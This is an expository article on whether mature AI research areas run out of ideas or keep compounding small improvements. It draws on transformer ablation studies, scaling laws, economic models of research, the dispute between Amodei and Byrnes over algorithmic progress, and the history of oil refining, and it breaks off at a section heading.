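# Diminishing Returns and Compounding Refinement in Mature AI Research Areas

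## What it means for a research area to mature

A research area is a body of work that shares a problem, a main approach and a way of measuring success. Most areas take off with a major idea, a change of approach that alters what later work builds on. Much of the effort afterwards goes into refinements, small improvements within the existing approach. After some years, people start to disagree about how much improvement is left. Some make an exhaustion claim, that the area or its main approach has little room left to improve. Others look at the same record and expect the refinements to keep adding up.

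### The transformer after nine years

The transformer is the design underneath nearly all large language models, the programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece. Researchers published it in 2017 and have proposed changes to it ever since. *The Modern Transformer Block*, a teaching page from Oakland University, describes the version common in 2026 as having the same high-level structure as the original but a different component in every slot. Sebastian Raschka (2025), who writes about machine learning, compared GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, two models from 2024 and 2025. He found them surprisingly alike and asked whether developers had changed anything fundamental or had only polished the same foundations. Some of the changes are small, such as a different way of keeping track of word order and a different function inside each layer. DeepSeek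 V3's use of "experts" could reasonably be called either a refinement or a major idea. The model splits most of its layers into many experts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

Two teams have tested such changes side by side. One of them, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), rebuilt more than forty changes in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* and compared each with a nearly plain transformer. Most brought no meaningful improvement. The team suggested that the original design might already be close to perfect, or that the reported gains might hold only in the settings where they were first found. They thought the second explanation more likely, partly because several of the changes that did help came from the codebase they used for the tests.

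Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise with nineteen newer modifications on models of 1.2 billion parameters (*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, 2026). They first trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points to measure how much its score varied by chance. Six modifications beat it and six fell short of it by more than twice that variation, and the other seven were indistinguishable from it. Only two of the six gains passed a statistical threshold strict enough to account for testing nineteen modifications, and one of those two failed to train at all at 3 billion parameters.

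The long list of failures suggests that this area is largely exhausted. But Zhao and colleagues also tested seven other promising modifications at the larger size, including the remaining survivor, and all seven still beat the unmodified model, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points of average accuracy. They trained the larger unmodified model only once, so an unlucky run would have inflated all seven gains. Still, the smallest gain is more than four times the variation they had measured at the smaller size.

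VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers* reported that Llion Jones, one of the transformer's eight inventors, told an audience he was "absolutely sick" of transformers. He urged researchers to explore more widely. But in an interview with the Japanese bank MUFG, he also said there was "still enormous value to be extracted" from transformer research.

### How researchers measure an improvement

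Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. The architecture is the set of operations the network performs on its input and the order it performs them in. The optimizer is the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of examples.

Researchers use two kinds of measure to judge whether a change helped. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Loss and benchmark scores usually improve or worsen together, but not always by similar amounts. When Zhao and colleagues replaced one step of the transformer's attention mechanism with a simpler function, the loss ended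 only 2.4% above that of the baseline, the older method against which researchers compare a new one. Accuracy across twelve benchmarks fell by 16 points, so anyone who checked only the loss would have underestimated the harm.

To measure what a single component contributes, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove the component or replace it with an older version and train the model again. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports ablations of the optimizer, the handling of word order and several other parts of a small transformer. For most components, the ablated model needed less than twice as much compute as the original to reach the same loss.

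That factor is the compute-equivalent gain, a unit that Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used to compare improvements of very different kinds. A gain of 5% on a mathematics test and a gain of 5% on a reading test need not be worth the same, and a 5% fall in loss is a different quantity again. Their procedure converts all of them into compute:

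1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and the improvement, and record its higher performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their cases is Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, an older OpenAI model that had taken about twenty times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain on those tests was above 20. The figure holds only for those tests, because twenty times the compute would also have improved the model at many tasks that a calculator doesn't help with.

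### Four meanings of diminishing returns

People use the phrase "diminishing returns" for at least four claims about an area, and they call for different evidence.

One claim is that the measure has reached its ceiling. If 2% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, even a perfect system would score only about 98%. Scores near that limit reach a plateau, a period in which an area's measured results barely improve. The test causes this plateau, and a harder or cleaner test would end it. This happens often enough to make progress hard to study. In a newsletter post published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, one writer complains that benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long-run trends.

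Shrinking absolute gains do not support the claim that a research area is exhausted, because absolute gains have to shrink as an error rate nears zero. If the error rate falls from 20% to 10% and then to 5%, the first step removes ten errors per hundred questions and the second removes only five. But the proportional gain is the same, since each step halves the errors and therefore the work of anyone who corrects them. Stated as accuracy, the same results go from 80% to 90% to 95%, and the proportional gains appear to shrink too, from 12.5% to 5.6%.

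A more serious claim is that proportional gains are shrinking. If the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, then to 7%, then to 6%, the successive cuts are 50%, 30% and 14%. But the slowdown is far milder if the lowest error the test allows is 5%. The error that researchers could still remove then falls from 15 points to 5, to 2, to 1, and the successive cuts are 67%, 60% and 50%.

The last claim is that the same proportional gain takes more effort than it used to. Suppose ten researchers halve the error in one year, the next halving takes twenty researchers a year, and the one after that takes forty. A chart of the results would show steady progress, but research productivity, the proportional rate of improvement divided by research effort, would have halved twice. Conversely, if half of the researchers leave for another field, progress may slow even though each remaining person achieves as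 much as before. Settling a dispute about research productivity therefore requires measuring effort as well as results.

### How small gains stack

The case for refinement rests on multiplication. If one change makes training 5% more efficient and another, independent change does the same, the two together give 1.05 × 1.05, or slightly more than 10%. Twenty such changes give

$$1.05^{20} \approx 2.65$$

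which means that the same compute does the work of 2.65 times as much. Nobody would call any one of the twenty a breakthrough.

This calculation depends heavily on the changes being independent. Two changes overlap when they fix the same problem. If both make training more stable, the later one has less instability to remove. If overlap halves the gain from every change, from 5% to 2.5%, the total is 1.025²⁰, or about 1.64×, instead of 2.65×. A tenfold gain would then take 94 changes, compared with 48 independent changes of 5%. Overlap on this scale is realistic. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9× for a set of changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7×.

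Overlap is also hard to tell apart from error. If ten of the twenty reported gains were flukes and the other ten were real and independent, the total would be 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63×, almost exactly what overlap gives. Researchers therefore can't tell from a disappointing total alone whether they need better experiments, to weed out mistakes, or changes that address different faults, to reduce overlap.

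### Returns to compute and returns to ideas

Much of the talk about diminishing returns in AI concerns compute, and there the returns have always diminished. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) established that the loss of a transformer falls along a power law as the compute, the data or the number of parameters grows. A later textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), writes such a law as

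$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where L is the loss, C the compute, L∞ a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A a constant. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss approaches the floor, and for language models it is small. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) works out what that means with the exponent from the 2020 paper, about 0.05, and no floor. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million times as much.

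Suppose the law has a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.05, and the present loss is 2.9. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.109, the next factor of ten lowers it by 0.097, and the one after that by 0.086. Each step closes the same 11% of the remaining gap to the floor but takes ten times as much compute as the last. The method stays the same throughout, so the shrinking gains come from the formula and not from a shortage of ideas.

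Ideas enter the formula by multiplying compute. An improvement with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 makes the model behave as if it had twice the compute, so 2C replaces C. If a laboratory on a fixed budget finds one such improvement every year, each one narrows the gap to the floor by only 3.4%, and the yearly drop in loss keeps shrinking even though the supply of ideas is constant. A laboratory with no new ideas and a budget that grows tenfold a year will reduce its loss faster. To learn whether ideas are running out, one has to hold compute fixed and measure how large the compute-equivalent gains are and how much research each one took.

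Estimates of this kind are rough. An Epoch AI newsletter post gives a personal best guess, not the organisation's estimate, that better algorithms and data together reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability about tenfold a year. Its 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, which is too wide to show whether the true rate had dropped from tenfold to fivefold.

Confusion between the two kinds of return surfaced in November 2024, after Bloomberg reported that a new OpenAI model had fallen short of the company's hopes. In Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, the economist Scott Sumner took the report as a sign of diminishing returns to data, arguing that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks will not learn ten times as much from a hundred more. The essayist Gwern replied in the comments that the field had known and measured this all along and had planned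 its models around it. He would count it as news if a model did worse than the known power law predicts, a criterion he repeats in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*. Even then, the cause might be a failed training run, a model only modestly larger than the last, or benchmarks that no longer tracked the loss, none of which would show that the field had run out of ideas.

A harder objection, from Forethought's essay, is that refinements have only lowered the constant in front of the scaling law, by a factor of about three a year, without improving its poor exponent. The essay argues that computer scientists would not count this as great progress on an intractable problem. The exponent matters, but a constant that falls threefold every year falls 243-fold in five years. The essay also overlooks improvements whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute used. Gundlach and colleagues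 found evidence that the transformer was one such improvement, relative to the design it replaced.

### Three views of a mature area

There are three broad views of mature areas. The first is that they run short of ideas. Sumner, for instance, holds that in competitive fields the most useful applications of a new approach come quickly and later ones are less useful. The second is that refinements compound, so an area can keep progressing without breakthroughs if enough small gains are real and independent. The third is that an approach can be nearly exhausted while its problem is far from solved, so that progress depends on a new approach, perhaps one with a better exponent. The views differ on questions of fact: whether past gains came from a few large changes or many small ones, whether reported small gains survive a fair test and combine, how fast research productivity falls, and what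 happened in older fields as they aged. People also disagree about whether anyone can recognise exhaustion, given that the next advance may disprove it, and about how much will change once AI agents can try thousands of refinements.

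## The view that mature areas run short of ideas

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher built his book *Scientific Progress* (1978) on a mismatch between what science produces and what it costs. First-rate discoveries had come at a roughly steady rate, while the resources behind them had grown exponentially. As Owen Cotton-Barratt explains in a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rescher inferred that discoveries grow only with the logarithm of resources:

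$$F = a \log R + b$$

where F is the number of first-rate discoveries so far, R the total resources invested so far, and a and b are constants. Every doubling of R yields the same number of discoveries, so each one costs more than the last.

The rising effort needed per discovery is easy to miss while a field is growing. Suppose each doubling of cumulative effort yields ten first-rate discoveries, and cumulative effort doubles every ten years. The field then makes ten such discoveries a decade and looks healthy. If its yearly effort stops growing, the next ten take about 14 years, the ten after that 29, and the ten after that 58. Rescher expected science to slow in this way once economies stopped growing.

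The formula covers only first-rate work. The total number of papers can keep rising as fast as the number of researchers, so an area can produce many refinements while its supply of major ideas stays steady or shrinks.

In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested the principle on 19th-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of people working in each discipline with the number of first-rate contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of manpower, except in the early phases, when it grew faster, roughly with the square root. The returns also fluctuated a great deal, which he took as a sign that science moves in cycles. This evidence is indirect because he counted people rather than ideas, and Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of people is a good proxy for the number of ideas.

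Rescher blamed the rising cost on instruments. In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (1996), he likened science to exploration through ranges of temperature, pressure and field strength. Once scientists have found what their equipment can reach, going further takes more powerful and expensive equipment. But Wagner-Döbler found no difference between physics and mathematics, although mathematicians needed little equipment. In Cotton-Barratt's more general explanation, a field contains many separate problems of widely varying difficulty, and people solve the easiest ones first.

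The science journalist John Horgan drew a bleaker conclusion in *The End of Science* (1996). He argued that nobody can discover evolution, relativity or the structure of DNA a second time, so later scientists will mostly fill in details or speculate about things they cannot test. Rescher did not expect science to end. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher (1928—)*, he held that every answered question raises at least one new one. For a research area, his position is easier to defend than Horgan's, since it requires only that the next answer take more effort.

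### The burden of knowledge

A field could also slow down because its researchers have more to learn, even if good ideas are as plentiful as ever. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) pointed out that to stand on the shoulders of giants, as Isaac Newton put it, "one must first climb up their backs", and the climb gets longer as knowledge accumulates. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or they can specialise, which makes them depend on colleagues. Jones gave the example of Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor, who worked out the microprocessor's architecture but needed Federico Faggin because they did not know how to turn it into a working chip.

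Jones looked for these effects in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories. He found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors and calculated that the age at first invention was rising by 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialisation, he checked how often solo inventors switched fields between patents. The probability of switching fell by about 6% per decade.

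Jones then compared fields by how much earlier knowledge their patents built on, measured from the patents each one cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents that built on more knowledge had larger teams, and their solo inventors switched fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while amusement device patents averaged 1.41. Yet inventors started at almost the same age in every field. In 31 of the 36 categories, that age was about 29. Jones's explanation is that people avoid fields that require more years of study for the same income, so inventors in fields with more to learn specialize more narrowly instead.

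*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies part of this method to AI. Its author collected 5,186 papers published between 1983 and 2023 in twelve long-standing journals and conferences, along with 1,422 widely cited preprints. The average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose, and rose faster among the preprints. He first called this good evidence of a growing burden. A commenter replied that students now have to publish more papers and may collaborate to manage it, and that citation habits change too. The author agreed that he had worded the claim too strongly and said the result only slightly shifted what he already believed. He had not measured specialisation or the age at which people start, and changes in those would have been harder to explain by academic habits.

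A further objection is that a new theory can make old knowledge unnecessary. The essay *against the burden of knowledge* gives the example of Copernican astronomy, where the next advance was to replace circular orbits with ellipses, and nobody needed the details of the older Ptolemaic system to do it. The example is slightly oversimplified, since Johannes Kepler, who introduced the ellipses, knew the older astronomy thoroughly. But the objection does apply to machine learning, where someone can work on transformers without having mastered the networks they displaced. This gives reason to expect that a new approach will reduce how much researchers have to learn, though that amount still grows within an existing approach.

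### Research as a series of draws

In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum proposed a model in which good ideas become rarer even if researchers have no more to learn than before. Each research attempt is a random draw that produces a design of some efficiency, and people use only the best design found so far. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) showed how much of this result holds for any distribution of efficiencies. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K. The chance of setting a record therefore falls from about one in ten on the tenth attempt to about one in a thousand on the thousandth.

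How much a record adds does depend on the distribution. In an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance that a draw exceeds x is e⁻ˣ, so high values are rare and each further unit is about 2.7 times rarer. This distribution has a convenient property. However high the current best is, a draw that beats it beats it by 1 on average. The k-th draw has a 1/k chance of setting a record and therefore adds 1/k to the expected best. After n draws the expected best is

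$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$$

which gives 2.9 for 10 draws, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in search adds about 2.3.

Whether that amounts to running short of ideas depends on what the draws represent. If they are efficiencies, the best design improves by 77% when search rises from 10 draws to 100, but by only 44% when it rises from 100 to 1,000. If they are logarithms of efficiency, every tenfold increase in search brings a tenfold improvement, because adding 2.3 to a logarithm multiplies the efficiency by ten. The efficiencies then follow a Pareto distribution, which has a much thicker tail, so extremely good designs are less rare. The table compares both cases with a third, in which efficiencies are spread evenly between 0 and a ceiling of 10.

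| Designs tried | Best efficiency, with a ceiling of 10 | Best efficiency, exponential draws | Best efficiency, if its logarithm is exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 19 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 179 |
| 1,000 | 9.99 | 7.5 | 1,782 |

The very large figures in the last column come from setting the mean of the logarithms to 1. With a mean of 0.1, each tenfold increase in search would improve efficiency by only 26%, but that percentage would stay constant.

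Research productivity falls in all three cases, because even with the thick tail, each equal step takes ten times as many attempts as the last. The cases differ when the number of attempts grows exponentially. With the thick tail, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, which was Kortum's result. With exponential draws, it rises by a steady amount, so the percentage rate falls towards zero. With a ceiling, it stops growing. Whether an area runs short of ideas or keeps compounding therefore depends on the tail of the distribution, which is hard to observe. Among 1,000 independent attempts, only seven or eight on average set a record, so if researchers publish only those, there is very little data for estimating the tail.

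Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar conclusion from Rescher's idea that returns are logarithmic. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly level while research spending has grown exponentially. The number of transistors on a chip, however, has doubled every couple of years. He suggests that the same logarithmic returns may explain both trends, because each new drug adds one to the total while each breakthrough in chipmaking multiplies the effect of the earlier ones.

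### The case for language models

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes two schools of thought about machine learning. One, which he loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, expects people to get close to the best an approach can do very quickly, given the data and hardware they have. In 2018 Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could nearly match the state of the art within three years, given the computers, data and non-AI software of 2017. The other school expects a huge number of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes leans towards the first school, but allows that a new paradigm may be hard to discover.

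Byrnes thinks the history of language models mostly supports him. The transformer made a huge difference, and so did training it with the right settings. One of those settings is how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text, and developers got it wrong until a 2022 correction known as Chinchilla. Byrnes suspects the mistake lasted so long partly because exposing it took a series of very large training runs. If so, the delay fits Rescher's account of instruments.

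Apart from those two advances, Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3× for splitting a model into experts, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2× for everything they left out, which multiply to 9×. The estimate is not very stable. His estimate in an earlier version of the post was 3–5×, and he raised it after readers pointed out techniques he had missed, many of them from the Chinese DeepSeek and Kimi models. One reader credited one of the missed techniques, the Muon optimizer, with about 2×.

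He treats hardware-specific optimisation separately. This means making a training setup run faster on particular chips, for example by storing numbers with fewer bits or moving data around less. He thinks it could bring a 20× gain over a careless first version, and perhaps 3× many months later, when the easy gains are gone. But the gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit. According to published figures that a reader collected, training runs reached 30% of peak chip speed on a single chip in 2019 and 38–43% on 16,000 newer chips in 2024. At 40%, better use of the same chips could speed up training by at most another 2.5×.

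As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Its creator, Andrej Karpathy, puts the cost of training it at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes splits that roughly 600-fold fall as follows:

$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600$$

The factor of 6 is for cheaper hardware, the 5 for better learning algorithms, the 2.5 for hardware-specific optimisation and the 8 for better data. Only the 6 rests on an outside estimate, Epoch AI's figure that the computation a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, or about 6× over seven years. The other factors have to multiply to 100, and Byrnes chose values that seemed reasonable to him. Giving data a large share makes sense, because GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational pages.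 But 20 for algorithms, 2.5 for optimisation and 2 for data would also give 100, and would fit the other school's view much better.

The split is therefore a guess. Byrnes says he did not check it in detail and has never trained a language model. Someone could test it by training nanochat on GPT-2's kind of data, or with GPT-2's algorithms, and measuring how much of the gain disappears.

### Maturity as rising cost

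Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, describes a maturing field without claiming that it is nearly exhausted. In *State of play of AI progress* (2025), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that AI was becoming more reliable at things researchers already knew it could do, while each further task was becoming more expensive to solve. Systems had also gained more parts, such as search, code execution and memory, and he expected any one change to have less effect as more parts were added. He cited a saying that machine learning has no new ideas, only new datasets. He added that one could even argue that research was slowing down, but that it would take years to know.

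By March 2026, in *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert expected a year or more of rapid progress. He still thought complexity would slow it, an argument he took from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Gros makes a similar argument about established sciences in general in *Pushing the Complexity Barrier*, using life expectancy and weather forecasting as cases. Lambert's example is post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. He says over 90% of the difficulty there lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He expects the industry to become extremely good at small improvements and worries that these will not produce the next paradigm. These claims concern effort and the kind of advance to expect, and they are compatible with years of better models.

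### Whether the stock of ideas is fixed

The draws in Kortum's basic model come from one fixed distribution, but new tools and discoveries in neighbouring fields change what researchers can try. Charles Jones accounts for this by letting each discovery become an ingredient of later ones, as the telephone, radio and semiconductors did for the smartphone. If a recipe can include or omit each ingredient, N ingredients allow 2ᴺ recipes, and each new ingredient doubles the number. With exponential draws, the best recipe improves with the logarithm of the number tried, so every doubling adds the same amount, about 0.7 times the average draw. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the efficiency of the best recipe does too, even if the distribution has no thick tail.

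This is a serious reply to the view that ideas run short, but it assumes that researchers learn how good every recipe is. In machine learning, that usually means training a model for each one. Zhao and colleagues tested nineteen transformer modifications, and trying every combination would have taken 524,288 training runs. Researchers can skip combinations that look hopeless, and there may be many. Jones repeats a story that the economist George Akerlof, on hearing how many recipes are possible, asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. But researchers need judgement to tell which combinations are hopeless, and the recipe model leaves out the work of acquiring it.

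New hardware is the clearest case of an outside supply of ideas, because every generation of chips makes new optimisations possible. Byrnes argues that much of the resulting progress should be credited to hardware. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another, and then gets back to 60% through clever programming. The engineers have made training 1.5× faster, but anyone who also counts the full power of the new chips will count that gain twice. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did something like this in 2025 when he guessed that algorithmic progress was worth about 4× a year. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that hardware and algorithmic progress are hard to separate, because new chips have features that are useless until someone rewrites the software for them. On Byrnes's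 accounting, though, an area's results could keep improving with every new generation of chips even if it had few ideas of its own left.

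## The view that small improvements compound

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei described AI progress as steady and made up mostly of small gains. He wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds many "compute multipliers", his term for compute-equivalent gains. Most are about 1.2×, some are about 2×, and occasionally one is about 10×. He guessed that their combined effect had reached about 4× a year.

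If every gain were 1.2×, the number needed to reach 4× would be

$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 1.2} \approx 7.6$$

or one every seven weeks. A year with a single 2× gain would need only four small ones. If overlap cut each 1.2× to 1.1×, it would take between 14 and 15 of them. A paper that Amodei's team published in 2020 had put algorithmic progress at about 1.68× a year, which takes only three gains of 1.2×. The flow had therefore become about two and a half times as fast, if both figures are right and measure the same thing. If the number of researchers grew by more than that, each of them was finding fewer gains even as the total sped up.

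Amodei used his figure to argue that the very low training cost of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was not unusual. If training costs fall 4× a year, a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost a quarter to a third as much. He judged DeepSeek-V3 to be about 2× worse than those models on the scaling curve, so a cost about one-eighth of theirs would have been normal. He credited its savings mostly to engineering, including better management of the memory that stores a model's computations on earlier text.

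Amodei sees the results of unpublished experiments, but he did not list the multipliers, and outsiders can't check them as they can the records of a public contest such as the nanoGPT speedrun. He was also arguing that DeepSeek's costs did not weaken the case for American export controls on chips, and a high rate of ordinary progress makes those costs look less surprising.

### Whether the multipliers count hardware

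Byrnes finds the 4× hard to believe. He reads Amodei as claiming at least 3,000× over seven years, since three of the 10× gains alone would give 1,000×. His own estimate for the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, is below 10×. He suspects Amodei of counting some hardware gains twice, as when buying more chips reduces chip speed and engineers then recover it. In another example, a company buys chips that can calculate with fewer bits per number, and its staff adapt the training method to use them. The price of training falls by a factor of 1.3, which Byrnes would also credit to the hardware.

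Amodei's wording partly supports this. He says that new generations of hardware shift the curve the same way ideas do. Just before giving the 4×, he notes that the 1.68× left out hardware and efficiency, and he later calls the 4× a trend in cost. The 4× therefore seems to describe how fast the cost of a given capability falls from all causes. A forecaster can safely multiply it by the growth in spending, but multiplying it by the growth in computing power counts better chips twice, because that growth already includes them.

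Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the 4×, however. If the computation a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, other sources account for about 3.1× a year (4 ÷ 1.3), or about six gains of 1.2×.

One of Byrnes's readers objected to the 3,000×, because Amodei had given 4× as the rate "today". Byrnes replied that he would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when more of the easy gains remained. The reader suggested that more researchers, and perhaps some help from AI, could explain it. Amodei's own figures allow a much lower total than 3,000×. He applies the 4× trend to 2023 and 2024, and if progress ran at 1.68× in each of the five years before, the total is

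$$1.68^5 \times 4^2 \approx 214$$

This is close to Byrnes's own figures. In his rough breakdown of the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, everything except cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 100. By these numbers, he and Amodei disagree more about what counts as an algorithmic improvement than about how far costs fell. Another reader thought compute multipliers obviously include better data, since a program had selected the educational pages used to match GPT-2 cheaply. Byrnes doubts that Amodei meant to include data.

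The label matters because a company that already uses its chips well has little left to gain from using them better, while independent improvements to the learning algorithm could continue for much longer. Byrnes's low figure for the learning algorithm is also uncertain. It rests largely on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, one of whom pointed out in the comments that the study stopped in mid-2023 and deliberately left out several later advances, including the Muon optimizer and new methods for handling long texts.

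### Oil refining after the breakthroughs

Industrial history has longer records, and outsiders have been able to examine the costs. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, traced the development of processes for "cracking" oil, or splitting its heavy molecules into smaller ones that can serve as petrol. He divided each process's history into an alpha phase, from the invention to the first commercial plant, and a beta phase of later improvement. He then calculated how much labour, fuel, raw material and capital each process used per 100,000 ton-miles of transport that its petrol made possible. The table gives the percentage changes derived from his figures.

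| Step | Labour | Fuel | Raw material | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the Burton process, 1913–22 | −84% | −46% | −38% | −23% |
| Replacing it with Tube and Tank, 1922 | +35% | −19% | +7% | −31% |
| Improving Tube and Tank, 1922–38 | −64% | −29% | −42% | −46% |
| Replacing it with Houdry, 1938 | +7% | −67% | +25% | +43% |
| Replacing Houdry with Fluid, 1938–42 | −83% | +128% | −26% | −38% |
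| Improving Fluid, 1942–55 | −50% | −67% | −27% | +50% |

Refiners reduced every input when they improved the Burton process, and did so again when they improved Tube and Tank. Each time they replaced one process with another, some inputs fell and others rose. Enos concluded that improving a process (the beta phase) mattered at least as much as introducing it (the alpha phase). He wrote that in the 1920s the improvements were as significant as the new processes by "almost any measure other than originality". The rise in capital at the end of the table is mostly inflation, because he recorded capital in current dollars and the cost of building refineries more than doubled between 1942 and 1955. After adjusting for that, capital per unit fell by about a third.

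Later work on the same industry supports his view. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, the Fluid process was no more profitable than its rivals when it appeared in 1942. It realised its potential over the next fifty years through a series of improvements, none of which equalled the original idea. *Managing process innovation through incremental improvements* (1994) found that the returns from later changes to refining processes had a higher present value than the returns from the new processes themselves.

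The comparison overstates the value of refinement, though, because a new process has to compete with an old one that engineers have been improving for years. When Tube and Tank arrived in 1922, it performed about as well as the Burton process, which had already had nine years of improvement. The next sixteen years of gains were possible only because someone had introduced the new process. Refinement also could not remove the Burton process's need to be shut down every day or so for cleaning, while Tube and Tank ran continuously.

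Enos's record can't show how much further the older processes could have improved, either. Work on each stopped when a better one arrived, possibly long before engineers ran out of improvements. He also selected only innovations that had succeeded, so the table leaves out any process that stayed poor despite years of work.

In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), Hollander used detailed cost data covering thirty years at several of Du Pont's rayon plants to measure how much each source of improvement had contributed. Technical change explained a very high proportion of the gains in productivity, and minor technical changes accounted for most of the fall in unit costs at most of the plants. This is more direct evidence for refinement than Enos's comparison, because Hollander separated minor changes from major ones, while Enos counted everything after the first commercial plant as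 improvement.

### Why refinement can go on for decades

One explanation is that changing one part of a system reopens choices in the others. In the original Houdry process, each vessel alternated between cracking oil and burning carbon off the catalyst, the material that drives the reaction. Engineers later gave each job its own vessel so that both could run continuously. They then had to move the catalyst between vessels, which the older design had not required. The plants of 1944 used an endless chain of buckets, which engineers had replaced with a stream of gas by 1950.

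Machine learning has similar dependencies. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of changes to the transformer produced a smaller combined gain than expected from their separate gains. Byrnes takes this to mean that the older and the modern transformer are each a package of components that work well together. Replacing one component then does extra harm because the new one doesn't fit the rest. For the same reason, a good change can look bad when researchers test it alone, and old ideas can be worth retesting after the surrounding design has changed.

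McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a mathematical model of such a system. A technology has many components, each with its own cost, and a change to one component also affects the costs of some others. People try to improve it by trial and error:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find every component whose cost depends on it, including the component itself.
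3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

In the simplest version every change affects the same number of components, d. After many attempts, the total cost c follows a power law in the number of attempts t:

$$c(t) \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The total number of components drops out of the exponent. A large technology takes longer to reach its steady rate of improvement, but only γ and d determine what that rate is.

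Interactions between components slow progress because one attempt has to get several things right at once. Suppose γ is 1, so a new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the starting cost. Suppose also that every component's cost has already fallen to 10% of its starting value.

| Components affected by each change | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Increase in total attempts needed to halve the cost |
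|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 2× |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 4× |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 8× |
| 5 | 1 in 3,840 | 32× |

Designers could therefore speed up improvement by making components less dependent on one another, even if no component became easier to improve.

When some components have more connections than others, the one that improves most slowly eventually accounts for most of the cost. If several components are equally slow, their improvements average out and the total cost falls steadily. If only one is that slow, the total cost barely moves for long periods, then drops sharply when an attempt to improve that component succeeds. The rule for making attempts stays the same throughout, so in this model neither a plateau nor a sudden jump shows that the supply of ideas has changed.

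McNerney and colleagues' model favors refinement in one important respect, by allowing component costs arbitrarily close to zero. This gives efficiency the thick tail that Kortum's model needs for steady growth. If every component had a minimum cost above zero, the curve would flatten as it approached that floor. In other respects the model understates the potential for improvement. The simulated designers guess at random, learn nothing from past attempts, and can never rearrange the connections between components, although McNerney and colleagues point out that real improvements often come from such rearrangement.

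### Experience curves

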